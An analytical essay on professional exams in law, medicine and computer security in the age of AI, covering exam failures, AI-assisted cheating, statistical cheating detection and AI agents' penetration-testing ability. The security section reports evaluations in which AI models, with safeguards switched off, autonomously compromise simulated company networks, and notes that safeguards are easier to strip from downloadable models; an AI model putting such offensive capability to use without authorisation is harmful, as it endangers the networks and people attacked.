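About 700 people had registered for the first sitting in Washington State, most of them at a convention centre in Yakima. Most could not start the exam because both the main network and its backup failed. Washington cancelled the exam for 647 people, about a fifth of everyone registered nationally. Candidates in Maryland and Missouri also had connection problems but finished after delays.

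NCBE attributed the Yakima failure to the venue's hardware and configuration, and said its own platform had worked as designed. Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, reported that the exam app also crashed or failed to load for people who did get online. The two accounts may be compatible, since an unreliable network can make sound software fail. The January rehearsal went well even when NCBE deliberately interrupted the systems, but it averaged only about 300 candidates per site.

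In August the American Bar Association's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, urged further oversight of bar exams. Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures* connects the vote to technical failures, most likely those in July. Delegates were probably also thinking of California's troubled launch of its own exam in February 2025, which led to lawsuits and cost $5.1 million, plus millions more in lost revenue and legal fees. Candidates have since agreed to a $1.35 million settlement with the company that proctored the exam, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*.

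Both episodes are relevant to proposals to allow AI in the exam, although neither involved cheating with it. An exam that gave every candidate the same AI system would need an even more dependable connection, and New York alone has about 10,000 candidates each July. NCBE now advises jurisdictions to have a backup that does not rely on the venue's main network, use several rooms and stagger start times (*July 2026 Washington NextGen UBE Makeup Exam Information*, 2026).

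Washington's Supreme Court offered some of the affected candidates admission without the exam, on certain conditions. Others could take a make-up exam in September, wait until February or withdraw with a refund (WSBA's *Supreme Court Order Sets Pathway Forward for Applicants* (2026)). The waiver probably let some people practise who would have failed the exam, so their later records could help show how well the exam protects the public.

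The group admitted by waiver is probably too small for researchers to detect a difference in something as rare as disciplinary action. Since 171 people took the make-up exam, fewer than 500 can have used the waiver. About one in five American candidates fails at the first attempt, so the waiver probably admitted fewer than 100 people who would have failed. Supervisors' ratings of ordinary work would be more informative. The state bar is also letting lawyers admitted by waiver take the exam in 2027, so researchers could compare volunteers' scores with their work, though the volunteers may not be typical.

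### AI in writing, grading and taking the exam

Andreas Oranje (2023), who manages NCBE's assessment programmes, was disappointed that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score, because a system with access to all the relevant expertise should answer correctly. Oranje suggests that AI could draft exam tasks, produce several versions of each, and grade clear-cut answers while passing difficult ones to a person. For high-stakes decisions, Oranje wants people involved at every critical point.

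California's February 2025 bar exam showed why questions drafted with AI need careful review. Two months later, the state bar disclosed that 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions had been developed with the help of AI, which angered many candidates and law teachers. An exam body can check such questions in the usual way, by having lawyers review them and trying them out on candidates before they count toward scores. Grading with AI is riskier in one respect, because candidates who learn what kind of answer the grader rewards can practise producing it, and their scores may rise without any improvement in their legal work.

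Oranje does not discuss whether candidates should be able to use AI. NCBE's current exam requires candidates to use its secure browser and supplies only selected reference material. NCBE limits the material partly because of an experiment in pilot tests with more than 2,500 law students and new lawyers. It gave some participants the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what a court may consider. Those who used the rules took longer and scored no better than participants who did not have them (NCBE (2024)).

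That result is weak evidence of how AI would affect scores. A candidate with a rulebook still has to find the right rule and apply it to the facts, whereas an AI system can do both in seconds. Access to AI would probably raise scores a great deal, and it would raise them most for the candidates who know least.

The main argument for allowing AI is that lawyers use it. In *To Restrict or Not to Restrict* (Law School Academic Support Blog, 2026), a law teacher describes talking to two senior lawyers who expect new recruits to use AI competently. One lawyer's firm tests applicants on it. An exam that excludes AI cannot directly test whether candidates can check its output or protect a client's confidential information while using it. Lawyers have a professional duty to do both, and one who files a document citing an invented case can harm a client as badly as one who misunderstands the law.

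Opponents can reply that candidates need unaided skill before they can supervise an AI. Someone who has never learned when a contract requires written evidence may not notice that an AI-drafted memo has the rule wrong. Allowing AI could also make scores harder to compare. Bar examiners use a statistical method called equating to adjust for small differences in difficulty, so that the same score represents the same level of performance on every version of the exam. If a new AI model appeared between the February and July exams, scores could rise sharply even if the candidates were no better. Candidates who could afford a stronger system would also have an advantage, unless the examiners gave everyone the same one.

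These arguments support testing the two abilities separately. The same law teacher proposes a supervised exercise in which candidates look for errors in an AI-generated analysis, verify its sources and explain whether it is fit for a client. For example, a candidate might receive a memo stating that a tenant can withhold rent, along with the three court decisions it cites, one of which supports the landlord. A good candidate would find the misreading and explain how it changes the advice. Candidates would have to work without a second AI system, because it might find the error for them.

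The University of Chicago Law School (2026) is trying a similar division in its teaching. In the 2026–27 academic year, students take exams in the core first-year courses in class, without the internet, electronic files or apps. They learn to use AI in a separate course on legal research and writing. The school reasons that first-year students are least able to judge AI output and have the most to gain from working through problems themselves. The policy is a reasonable model for a licence, though it is too new for anyone to know whether students taught this way become better at catching AI's mistakes.

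The strongest case is for keeping the existing bar exam papers free of AI and adding a short exercise on checking AI's work. This would preserve evidence of what candidates know and add some evidence of how they handle a tool they are likely to use. Only observation at work can show how they use AI over weeks on a real case.

### Oregon's portfolio route

Learning under a practising lawyer is older than the written bar exam. Early American lawyers trained in law offices, and examiners often questioned them orally, sometimes very casually. Griggs recounts one lawyer's memory of Abraham Lincoln conducting the exam while taking a bath. States later adopted written exams partly because oral exams were an unreliable barrier to entry.

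Oregon has revived supervised practice in a more structured form. Its Supreme Court approved the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in 2023, and the route opened in May 2024. A law graduate works under an experienced lawyer for at least 675 hours, or about 17 weeks full-time. The graduate must produce at least eight pieces of legal writing and lead at least two client interviews or counselling sessions and at least two negotiations. The supervisor assesses the interviews and negotiations, and the state's bar examiners grade the finished portfolio.

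The portfolio covers work that examiners cannot observe through a written exam. Griggs cites research by Deborah Jones Merritt and colleagues, who argue that a two-day exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate with an opponent. The graduate also works on real cases, so examiners need not assume that performance on invented problems will carry over to real ones.

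Portfolios are harder to compare than exam scores. One graduate may spend the whole period on simple wills, while another helps with a complicated commercial dispute. Eight documents are also a small sample, and the candidate may submit only the best ones. Candidates can transfer a NextGen score between participating jurisdictions, but another state that receives an Oregon portfolio has to decide how far to trust Oregon's judgement.

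Supervision also takes a lot of time. If a supervisor spent one hour with the candidate for every ten the candidate worked, each portfolio would require about 68 hours of supervision, or about 675,000 hours a year for New York's 10,000 July candidates. Law firms already spend much of this time training new lawyers, so the extra time would be less than that. Graduates who cannot find a job with a willing supervisor would still need another route, which is a good reason to offer the portfolio alongside an exam.

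### Whose work is in the portfolio?

The written part of a portfolio is a particular problem because a candidate can draft a memo with AI, and an examiner who reads the finished document has little chance of telling. Software that claims to detect AI writing can flag honest people, as proctoring software does. Legal writing is also formal and repetitive, so a careful person and a machine may produce very similar documents.

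Collecting more work samples helps little if incompetent candidates can use AI. Suppose 70% of candidates are competent, and a competent candidate's memo meets the standard 90% of the time, compared with 60% for an incompetent candidate working unaided. If all eight memos in a portfolio meet the standard, there is a 98% chance that the candidate is competent. If AI raises the incompetent candidate's success rate to 85%, the chance that a candidate with eight good memos is competent falls to 79%, not far above the initial 70%.

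The supervisor can supply much of the missing evidence. If supervisors approved 95% of competent candidates and 30% of incompetent ones, approval would raise the chance that the candidate with eight good memos is competent from 79% to 92%. All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the memos and the supervisor's verdict are independent evidence. They would not be independent if the supervisor had also seen only polished drafts.

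The supervisor's knowledge is therefore most valuable when it comes from watching the candidate work. For example, a tenant facing eviction might mention during an interview that some of the rent was paid in cash. A supervisor in the room can see whether the candidate notices and asks for receipts. The bar examiner later sees a memo that discusses the missing receipts, but an AI system could have suggested that point. The supervisor can also change the facts in conversation and ask what the candidate would do next, much like the oral checks some universities use.

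Drafts and notes provide some further evidence, since an early draft may show a mistake that the candidate later corrected, but AI can also produce a convincing set of drafts. Examiners could instead ask for one or two documents written in the office without AI and compare them with the rest of the portfolio. A large difference in quality would justify a conversation with the candidate but would not prove dishonesty, since people write worse under time pressure.

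A complete ban on AI in the portfolio would make little sense if the candidate's employer expects lawyers to use it. Candidates could state what the AI system did for each document and what they checked or changed, and supervisors could confirm the parts they had seen. The examiners would then know which documents showed unaided skill and which showed assisted performance. Candidates could lie, but lying to the examiners would be much riskier than openly using a permitted tool.

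Supervisors may be generous because they like the candidate or need another licensed lawyer in the office. Oregon's examiners independently check the written work, but they rely on the supervisor's account of the interviews and negotiations. They could sit in on a small random sample of these, with the client's consent, or review recordings. If the examiners regularly gave lower marks than a particular supervisor, they could give that supervisor's assessments less weight.

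Written exams also depend on trustworthy officials. The Arkansas Supreme Court found that 82 people had wrongly received passing scores between 2020 and 2024, and the former official who oversaw the exam faces 65 unproven felony charges over alleged tampering (Hill (2026), in *Arkansas finds 82 who shouldn't have passed the bar*).

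## Medicine: open-book tests and observed practice

American lawyers usually stop taking exams once they pass the bar, but medical specialists keep taking them throughout their careers. Many specialists now take these tests at home and can consult almost any source.

To get a licence, most doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams taken in supervised test centres. After several years of hospital training, called residency, a doctor can take a specialty board's certification exam, which is also supervised. *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (Schnabel, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that close to 800,000 physicians maintain this voluntary certification through the 24 boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS).

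Boards used to issue certificates for life. By the mid-2000s, new certificates from all 24 boards expired, and doctors typically had to pass a supervised exam about every ten years to renew them. Many doctors found these exams costly and remote from their work, while other critics thought ten years was too long between checks of a doctor's knowledge. In 2014 the anaesthesiologists' board replaced its exam with a steady supply of short online questions. Eighteen boards now offer this format, called longitudinal assessment. It is meant to teach as well as test, so doctors see an explanation after each answer.

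### What AI scores on medical exams

Longitudinal assessments were still spreading when chatbots began to pass medical exams. In 2023 researchers gave ChatGPT more than 250 multiple-choice questions from a review book for clinical informatics, the specialty concerned with medical data and software. It answered 74% correctly, according to a family doctor's column, *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 6/26/23* (Dr. Jayne, 2023). In August 2025 OpenEvidence, whose AI search tool many American doctors use at work, announced that its system had scored 100% on USMLE questions.

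High scores do not guarantee that patients benefit. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that did not use them. Some users left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion.

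An exam question gives the relevant facts in a tidy order, but in a consultation somebody has to draw them out of the patient. This trial used models from 2024 and people with no medical training, so trials of doctors working with AI are a better guide to professional use.

### The Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies general internists and specialists such as cardiologists. It introduced its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA) in 2022. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment*, by ABIM's president (McDonald, 2026), reports that nearly 90,000 physicians were taking the LKA in February 2026. ABIM reported in August that 85% of the doctors due for assessment in 2026 had chosen the LKA over the ten-year exam.

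LKA participants receive 30 questions every quarter, or 600 over five years, and must open at least 500 of them. They have five minutes for each question and an extra 30 minutes a year to use as needed. The ten-year exam has up to 240 questions and takes a full day in a test centre, where candidates can consult one medical reference work, UpToDate (ABIM's *Your Assessment Options*). The LKA's limit was four minutes per question until 2025, when ABIM raised it because some participants were dissatisfied. ABIM (2024) found that doctors took slightly less than two minutes on average even under the old limit.

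A correct answer within the time limit earns credit. ABIM adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions each doctor received, and from the second year it sends quarterly reports that compare the doctor with other participants and with a provisional pass mark. ABIM decides whether a doctor has passed only after five years. Doctors who joined in 2022 should get their results by the end of March 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will fail.

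With so many questions, a doctor's score depends little on which ones they happen to receive. For a doctor who knows the answers to 70% of all the questions ABIM could ask, the standard error is about 2 percentage points over 500 questions, compared with 3 points over 240. But if the same doctor let an AI system that is right 95% of the time answer one question in five, the expected score would rise to 75%. That 5-point inflation is larger than the gain in precision, and asking more questions would not reduce it.

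### Copying a question and asking about it

ABIM allows LKA participants to use any resource except another person. Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for ABIM, confirm in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* that this includes AI tools. At a meeting in May 2026, McDonald explained that doctors may consult whatever they would use in practice, but that copying full questions and answer choices anywhere, including into an AI system, violates copyright and the LKA's code of conduct (ABIM (2026)).

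The code is stricter than that explanation. It forbids participants to reproduce, adapt or transmit a question "in whole or in part", or to reconstruct one from memory (ABIM). It does not mention AI, but a doctor who typed one sentence of a question into a chatbot would apparently break it, although ABIM's public warnings refer to whole questions.

These rules are meant to keep the questions secret. Hundreds of physicians write and review them, and ABIM has to discard any that leak, according to ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025). A chatbot's operator may store what users type, so ABIM no longer fully controls a pasted question.

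Secrecy is a good reason for the rule, but it has little to do with how much of the answer comes from the doctor. Suppose a question is about which test to order for a woman of 58 whose blood pressure stays high on three drugs and whose potassium is low. One doctor suspects primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure, and asks an AI system how to test for it in someone taking those drugs. This doctor has made the diagnosis and is looking up a detail. Another doctor summarises the patient's condition in different words and asks the AI system what to do. The AI system then makes the diagnosis as well as choosing the test, as it would have if the doctor had pasted in the question.

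McDonald's explanation seems to permit both queries, though ABIM could treat the summary as a forbidden adaptation. Either way, a doctor who takes thirty seconds to reword a question can get almost all the benefit of pasting it.

The researchers who tested ChatGPT on informatics questions argued that chatbots undermine open-book renewal because they can produce a passing score for someone who understands none of the material. Gray and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk and call for research on how the use of resources affects the LKA's validity. In their survey of endocrinologists, 87% said they had learned something by consulting resources during the assessment, so looking things up is normal.

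ABIM can reply that doctors also describe patients to AI systems at work, so a test of practice should let them do the same. But the score would then reflect assisted performance, and participants choose their own assistants. Schnabel and colleagues say that a test used for pass or fail decisions should give everyone similar access to resources, which a doctor with a leading AI system and another with an old textbook do not have.

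ABIM could reduce both problems by building an AI system into the LKA, as it built UpToDate into the test-centre exam. The questions would stay on ABIM's servers, everyone would have the same help, and ABIM could check the record of each query to see whether the doctor had asked for a diagnosis or a detail. Participants could still use another system on a second device, but they would have less reason to. McDonald has said that responsible use of AI may become part of the assessment as it becomes essential to standard practice.

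### Enforcement and data forensics

In February 2026 McDonald announced that ABIM had temporarily suspended a small number of doctors from the LKA for breaking its rules. In an even smaller number of severe cases, ABIM had invalidated the doctor's LKA, and those doctors must now take a proctored exam. Offenders can also lose their certification. McDonald said the rules forbid pasting questions into AI tools, but did not say how many doctors ABIM had punished or how many of them had used AI.

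Physicians were sharing exam questions long before AI chatbots. In 2010 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sanctioned 139 physicians who had sought or shared exam questions through a test-preparation company, and the board removed hundreds of questions from its exam pool (Becker's Hospital Review's *Internal Medicine Board Cites 144 Physicians for Cheating on Exam*).

ABIM looks for cheating using data forensics, the statistical analysis of candidates' answers. It does not publish its methods, but testing organisations commonly begin with response times. They estimate how long a question should take from its length, its difficulty and the candidate's usual pace. A doctor who correctly answers a long, difficult question in fifteen seconds may have seen it before, though forty such answers would be much stronger evidence than one. Someone who pastes every question into a chatbot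 may instead take about the same time on easy and difficult questions.

Unlikely patterns of answers can also reveal a leak. Most people do better on easy questions than on hard ones, so a doctor who misses easy questions and gets hard ones right may have seen some of the hard ones in advance. An analyst can check for this more directly by comparing the doctor's results on old questions, which may have leaked, with results on new ones. If a question suddenly becomes easier for everybody, it has probably leaked.

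Analysts also look for people who make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors both got the same 20 questions wrong, and each question had three equally tempting wrong answers. If they worked independently, they would choose the same wrong answer about seven times. For any one pair, the probability of 18 or more matches is about one in 4.4 million, but 90,000 people form about four billion pairs. If every pair had missed 20 of the same questions, a search through all of them would turn up roughly 930 such cases by chance. Real pairs often answer different questions, but an analyst still needs a very strict threshold or some independent reason to suspect a particular pair. Permitted AI use makes matches harder to interpret, because two honest doctors who consult the same system may copy the same mistakes from it.

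These methods are much better at finding leaked questions than at finding questions pasted into AI. A doctor who pastes in every question does equally well on old and new ones, and gets the same answers in about the same time as a doctor who rewords them. Unusual response times might show that someone is using AI, but using AI is allowed. ABIM also says it monitors AI tools for leaked questions, but doesn't explain how. It could give a chatbot the first half of a secret question and see whether the chatbot can complete it, but this would work only if the developer had trained the chatbot on text that users had pasted in.

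### Other specialty boards

The American Board of Family Medicine began piloting a similar assessment in 2019. Dr. Jayne says doctors answer questions each quarter using textbooks, journals or websites, and attest that they have followed the rules and consulted nobody else. Dr. Jayne suggested adding a promise not to use AI, and expected a "general revolt" if the board returned to proctored exams. Such a promise would be clearer than ABIM's rule about copying, but just as hard to enforce at home.

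The anaesthesiologists' programme, MOCA Minute, was named after its original limit of one minute per question, which may be long enough to consult a chatbot.

The boards chose their common security guidelines before cheating with AI was a concern. Schnabel and colleagues list 32 measures, including time limits and a signed code of conduct, which experts rated as cheap and easy to introduce. The experts finished their work in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. By late 2024 the boards were discussing how doctors might use AI to cheat on longitudinal assessments, according to *AI's Potential to Transform Assessments* (ABMS, 2024).

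If ABIM no longer trusts someone, it can send them to its existing supervised exam. ABMS (2023) reported that, as of April 2023, eight of the 24 boards no longer offered a traditional secure exam. Unless those boards have since restored one, they would need to create a new check for anyone they caught cheating.

### Exams with simulated patients

Medical schools and licensing bodies use simulated patients to test skills that written questions cannot, such as examining a patient or calming a frightened one. The exam is usually called an OSCE (objective structured clinical examination). Candidates move through a series of rooms, known as stations, spending perhaps ten or fifteen minutes in each. In one, an actor might play a man with chest pain and give every candidate the same answers to the same questions. The actor or an examiner then completes a checklist, recording, for example, whether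 the candidate asked if the pain spread to the arm, listened to the heart and explained what would happen next.

The score depends heavily on which cases come up, because someone who handles chest pain well may struggle with a depressed teenager. Test developers measure this with reliability, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently an exam would rank the same candidates if it used different cases. Schnabel and colleagues recommend at least 0.80 for pass or fail decisions in longitudinal assessments. In a 2011 review of published OSCEs, Brannick and colleagues found an average of 0.66 across stations.

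Adding stations would make the exam more reliable. If an exam has reliability *r*, a version *k* times as long should have reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), according to the Spearman-Brown formula. Raising reliability from 0.66 to 0.80 requires a *k* of about 2.1, so an exam with ten stations would need 21. Each extra station needs a room, a trained actor and often an examiner.

Cost was a frequent complaint about the USMLE's version, Step 2 Clinical Skills, which began in 2004. Candidates saw 12 simulated patients in a day at one of a few centres around the country, and paid about $1,300 plus travel. About 95% of students from American medical schools passed at the first attempt, so these students together paid roughly $26,000 in fees for each failure. The exam's owners suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They planned to bring back a revised version, but abandoned the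 exam in January 2021.

The high pass rate does not prove that the exam was useless. Students had to take it, which gave schools a reason to teach the skills it tested, so the exam may have prevented more failures than it found. The USMLE still tests some communication and clinical reasoning with written questions and computer simulations. Many medical schools run their own OSCEs, but a state licensing board cannot assume that every school sets the same standard.

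A simulated-patient exam is harder to pass with a chatbot's help if it takes place in a supervised room, although AI systems have become good at the conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) compared AMIE, a Google system, with primary care doctors in text-message consultations with patient actors. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses, and specialists rated it higher on most other measures. Typing probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they normally see and hear their patients, and nobody had to do a physical examination. A simulated-patient exam taken by video from home would therefore need the same precautions as a written one.

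### When a supervisor trusts a trainee to work alone

Supervisors see trainees with real patients for years, which adds little extra work because the patients have to be treated anyway. American residency programmes rate each trainee twice a year on scales called milestones, which cover medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism, communication and other competencies. On the scale most programmes used in the late 2010s, a 4 out of 5 meant the trainee was ready for unsupervised practice. In a related method called entrustment, supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular task. A supervisor might leave a trainee alone at night to admit patients with pneumonia but insist on being in the room when the same trainee inserts a chest drain.

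These judgements predict some aspects of later work. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, followed 1,349 primary care doctors into their first year of practice and analysed 87,885 patient surveys. Among patients of doctors whose supervisors had rated their communication highly, 83.2% gave the best possible overall rating, compared with 79.7% among patients of doctors whose supervisors had rated them lower. The study covers under 3% of the trainees who finished in those years, mostly because the others went to work at places that did not use the survey.

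Supervisors' ratings have been worse at predicting whether patients survive. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. Certification exam scores predicted how likely the doctors' patients were to die within seven days of admission, but milestone ratings did not, even the rating for medical knowledge.

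One likely reason is that supervisors give most trainees good ratings. In the primary care study, 82% of doctors had a high rating for professionalism six months before they finished training, which leaves little variation to compare with patients' outcomes. Some programmes may also rate more generously than others. Supervisors can observe kindness and clarity more easily than a gap in knowledge that matters only in rare cases, so it makes sense that their ratings predict patients' experiences better than deaths. A certifier that wants evidence of both needs exam results as well as supervisors' ratings.

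### Exam scores and patients' outcomes

There is now evidence that LKA scores also predict patient care. ABIM (2025) announced a study of hospitalists' LKA scores, and ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes another of internists who work outside hospitals. In October 2026 ABIM summarised a third, on how endocrinologists changed their prescribing after new diabetes guidelines recommended two classes of drugs for high-risk patients. The table shows these results alongside those for the supervised certification exam. Each result compares the highest-scoring quarter of doctors with the lowest-scoring quarter.

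| Doctors and test | Patients | Result for the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 6,898 new hospitalists, supervised exam | 455,120 hospital stays, 2017–2019 | 8.0% fewer deaths within seven days; 9.3% fewer readmissions |
| More than 4,000 hospitalists, LKA | More than 260,000 hospital stays | 8% fewer deaths within seven days; 5% fewer readmissions |
| 7,089 outpatient internists, LKA | Nearly 900,000 people | 28.6% received a test or treatment of little value, against 31% |
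| Endocrinologists, LKA | People with type 2 diabetes, 2018–2022 | Over 30% larger rise in use of one recommended drug class; no difference for the other |

In the LKA study of hospitalists, the difference in deaths was 4.1 per 1,000 hospital stays, or about one death per 240 stays. All four studies are correlational, like the older research on certified doctors. But the study of the supervised exam compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics, which rules out the simplest explanation, that high scorers work at better hospitals. ABIM's own researchers led at least three of the four studies. A review by the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada reached similar conclusions from 44 studies of more than a million physicians, though the Council also runs licensing exams.

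An open-book test taken at home predicted deaths about as well as a supervised exam. But the hospitalists and internists in these studies joined the LKA in 2022 or 2023, and the researchers used their first-year scores. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and the early versions were much weaker than current systems. The results are good evidence that the open-book format worked when doctors got help mostly from UpToDate and search engines, but they provide little evidence about scores from 2026.

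Heavy use of AI would probably weaken the link between doctors' exam scores and their patients' risk of death. In a simple model, doctors' knowledge follows a bell curve, patients' risk of death falls steadily as that knowledge rises, and patients of doctors scoring in the top quarter are 8% less likely to die than patients of those in the bottom quarter. If one doctor in ten, regardless of knowledge, let AI answer everything and so reached the top quarter, the difference would shrink to about 6.6%. If one in five did, it would shrink to about 4.8%. It would shrink further if the doctors who knew least used AI most.

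Researchers could easily miss such a change. In the study of the supervised exam, the 95% confidence interval around the 8% difference ran from 3.1% to 13.0%. If a new study of similar size found a difference of 4.8%, researchers could not rule out chance as the reason for the drop from 8%.

The link between higher scores and better care could also persist for a new reason. If doctors use the same AI systems on the ward as they do in the LKA, their scores may partly reflect how well they work with AI, a skill that would also benefit their patients. But the scores would then be a weaker measure of what a doctor could do if the system failed or gave bad advice. ABIM could distinguish skill with AI from unaided skill by giving a random sample of LKA participants a short supervised test without AI, then checking whether that score or the LKA score better predicts how their patients fare.

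## Security: hacking exams that ban or allow AI

An examiner in computer security can build a real network, let a candidate break into it and reset it for the next person, whereas a medical exam has to use an actor as the patient. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses. OffSec, a training company that has used practical exams since the mid-2000s, offers one of the best-known certifications for this work, the OSCP+. A chatbot that can only answer questions poses little threat to a practical exam, but AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own, can now do the hacking too.

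### Six machines in a day

The candidate connects from home to a private network of vulnerable machines and has 23 hours and 45 minutes, including meals and sleep, to take control of them. The written report is due within the next 24 hours.

Three of the six machines stand alone. OffSec awards 10 points for getting into each one as an ordinary user and another 10 for taking full control of it. The other three form a small company network worth 40 points, and the candidate starts with one employee's username and password, as if an attacker had already stolen them. The pass mark is 70 out of 100. Since the stand-alone machines total only 60 points, nobody can pass without earning at least 10 on the company network.

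Each machine contains at least one file of secret text that the candidate can read only after breaking in. The candidate submits the text through an online form and puts a screenshot of it in the report. The report must explain the attack clearly enough for a competent reader to repeat it. A candidate who breaks into a machine but documents the attack badly may get no points for that machine.

The exam is open-book, so candidates can use their notes and search the web. They can also run free tools such as Nmap, which lists the services running on a machine. They may not use commercial tools, or programs that scan for weaknesses in bulk or exploit them automatically. They may use Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made attacks, against only one machine of their choice. OffSec says it wants to evaluate skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process". It banned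 chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release, according to ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams*.

The CISSP, a certification for people who design and manage security, mostly tests knowledge. Candidates answer 100 to 150 multiple-choice and similar questions in three hours at a test centre. The certifier, ISC2, also requires five years of relevant work, though a degree can replace one of them.

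OffSec has long criticised multiple-choice exams, and its *Offensive Security Online Exam Proctoring* (2018) says most technical certifications that use them do not guarantee a candidate's technical level. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but a practical exam does shorten the extrapolation step in Kane's argument, because a candidate who has broken into five machines has shown the ability to break into at least some. Generalisation is weaker, since six machines are a small sample of what a tester will meet at work. The CISSP covers much more of the field. OffSec does not publish pass rates for the OSCP+, so outsiders can't tell how selective it is.

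### What AI agents can do on similar tasks

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine weaknesses and came second overall, behind one professional. About 82% of its submissions were valid, implying roughly two false alarms among eleven. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The existing agent systems in the study did worse than most of the professionals. Agents also had more trouble than people with programs operated through windows and menus.

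Agents have improved much since then. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI.

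AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If the true success rate were under about 78%, the probability of 12 successes in a row would be below 5%.

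AISI did not use OffSec's machines, but an agent that can do this would very probably pass the OSCP+, where the examiners do plant weaknesses and the candidate has more than four times as long. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders makes it hard to draw conclusions about attacks on real companies, but it matters much less for the comparison with the exam, because nobody appears to defend OffSec's machines either.

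AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a candidate using the public version might have some requests refused. Safeguards are easier to remove from models that anyone can download. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on AISI's internal tests, and AISI found a narrower gap in early 2026. If the 2025 gap held, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview's April result between October 2026 and February 2027. But AISI warns that past gaps do not predict whether downloadable models will match the recent large jumps.

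### What a pass proves when an agent could have earned it

The secret text from an exam machine proves that someone or something broke in, but not that the candidate did. Before AI agents, a candidate who wanted to cheat needed leaked solutions or a skilled accomplice with a day to spare. An agent can provide the same help cheaply, and it doesn't have to be good enough to pass alone. A candidate who can only get into the three stand-alone machines as an ordinary user earns 30 points. If an agent takes over the company network, the total reaches 70, just enough to pass.

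The practical exam therefore depends on supervision as much as a written one does. If the proctors keep AI out, a pass is still good evidence of unaided skill. Employers might reasonably ask why unaided skill matters if an agent can find more weaknesses for less money.

One answer, as in law, is that somebody has to check the AI's work. A tester who can't reproduce an attack may report a false alarm, and someone has to keep the agent away from systems the client hasn't given permission to attack. People who have broken into machines themselves are plausibly better at both tasks, but the OSCP+ doesn't test either directly.

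An exam could instead test how well candidates work with AI. But if AI agents can pass alone, examiners would have to award marks for other skills, such as rejecting the agent's false alarms or explaining to a client which weakness to fix first.

### Why OffSec and other certifiers keep AI out

OffSec bans chatbots and language models from all its exams except one, the OSEE. It says that AI is now so capable that using it resembles getting help from another person, and that pasting in a question shares confidential exam material. OffSec also wants to know how much of its course the candidate has understood, and expects that candidates with access to AI would rely on it instead of their own methods.

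OffSec is less consistent in its objection to automation. Another of its exams allows programs that find and exploit weaknesses automatically but still bans chatbots. Comparing chatbots with human help explains this difference better. An automatic exploitation program tries attacks that its author built in, and the candidate has to recognise where it might work, whereas a chatbot can suggest where to look.

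The line between permitted and banned AI is hard to draw in practice. OffSec lets candidates use AI features that do not take direct prompts, including the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. A candidate who searches for an error message may read an AI system's explanation of it, but may not put the same message into ChatGPT. OffSec probably has little choice but to allow the summaries if it wants to keep web search, since candidates can't easily avoid them.

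Other certifiers keep AI out by cutting off the internet. GIAC, which offers security certifications, lets candidates bring an armful of printed books and notes but no electronic files. It expects anyone within 60 miles of a test centre to take the exam there. Its integrity policy also forbids entering exam content into sites such as ChatGPT.

CREST certifies penetration testers and bases one of its exams on what the British government's CHECK scheme expects of testers. Candidates take its practical exams in test centres, on machines CREST has set up without internet access (CREST (2024)). They can bring up to 100 megabytes of their own notes and scripts if they upload them at least 24 hours ahead. CREST's *Terms and Conditions for use of File Uploader Facility* (2024) forbids files that contain answers. CREST keeps the files for three months and can inspect them if it suspects dishonesty.

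The size limit also happens to keep out useful AI models. Even at half a byte per parameter (a number the model learned in training), 100 megabytes would hold only 200 million parameters, and capable models have many billions. Candidates can still use AI to help write their scripts beforehand, but they could do the same before a real job, and they would still have to choose the right script during the exam.

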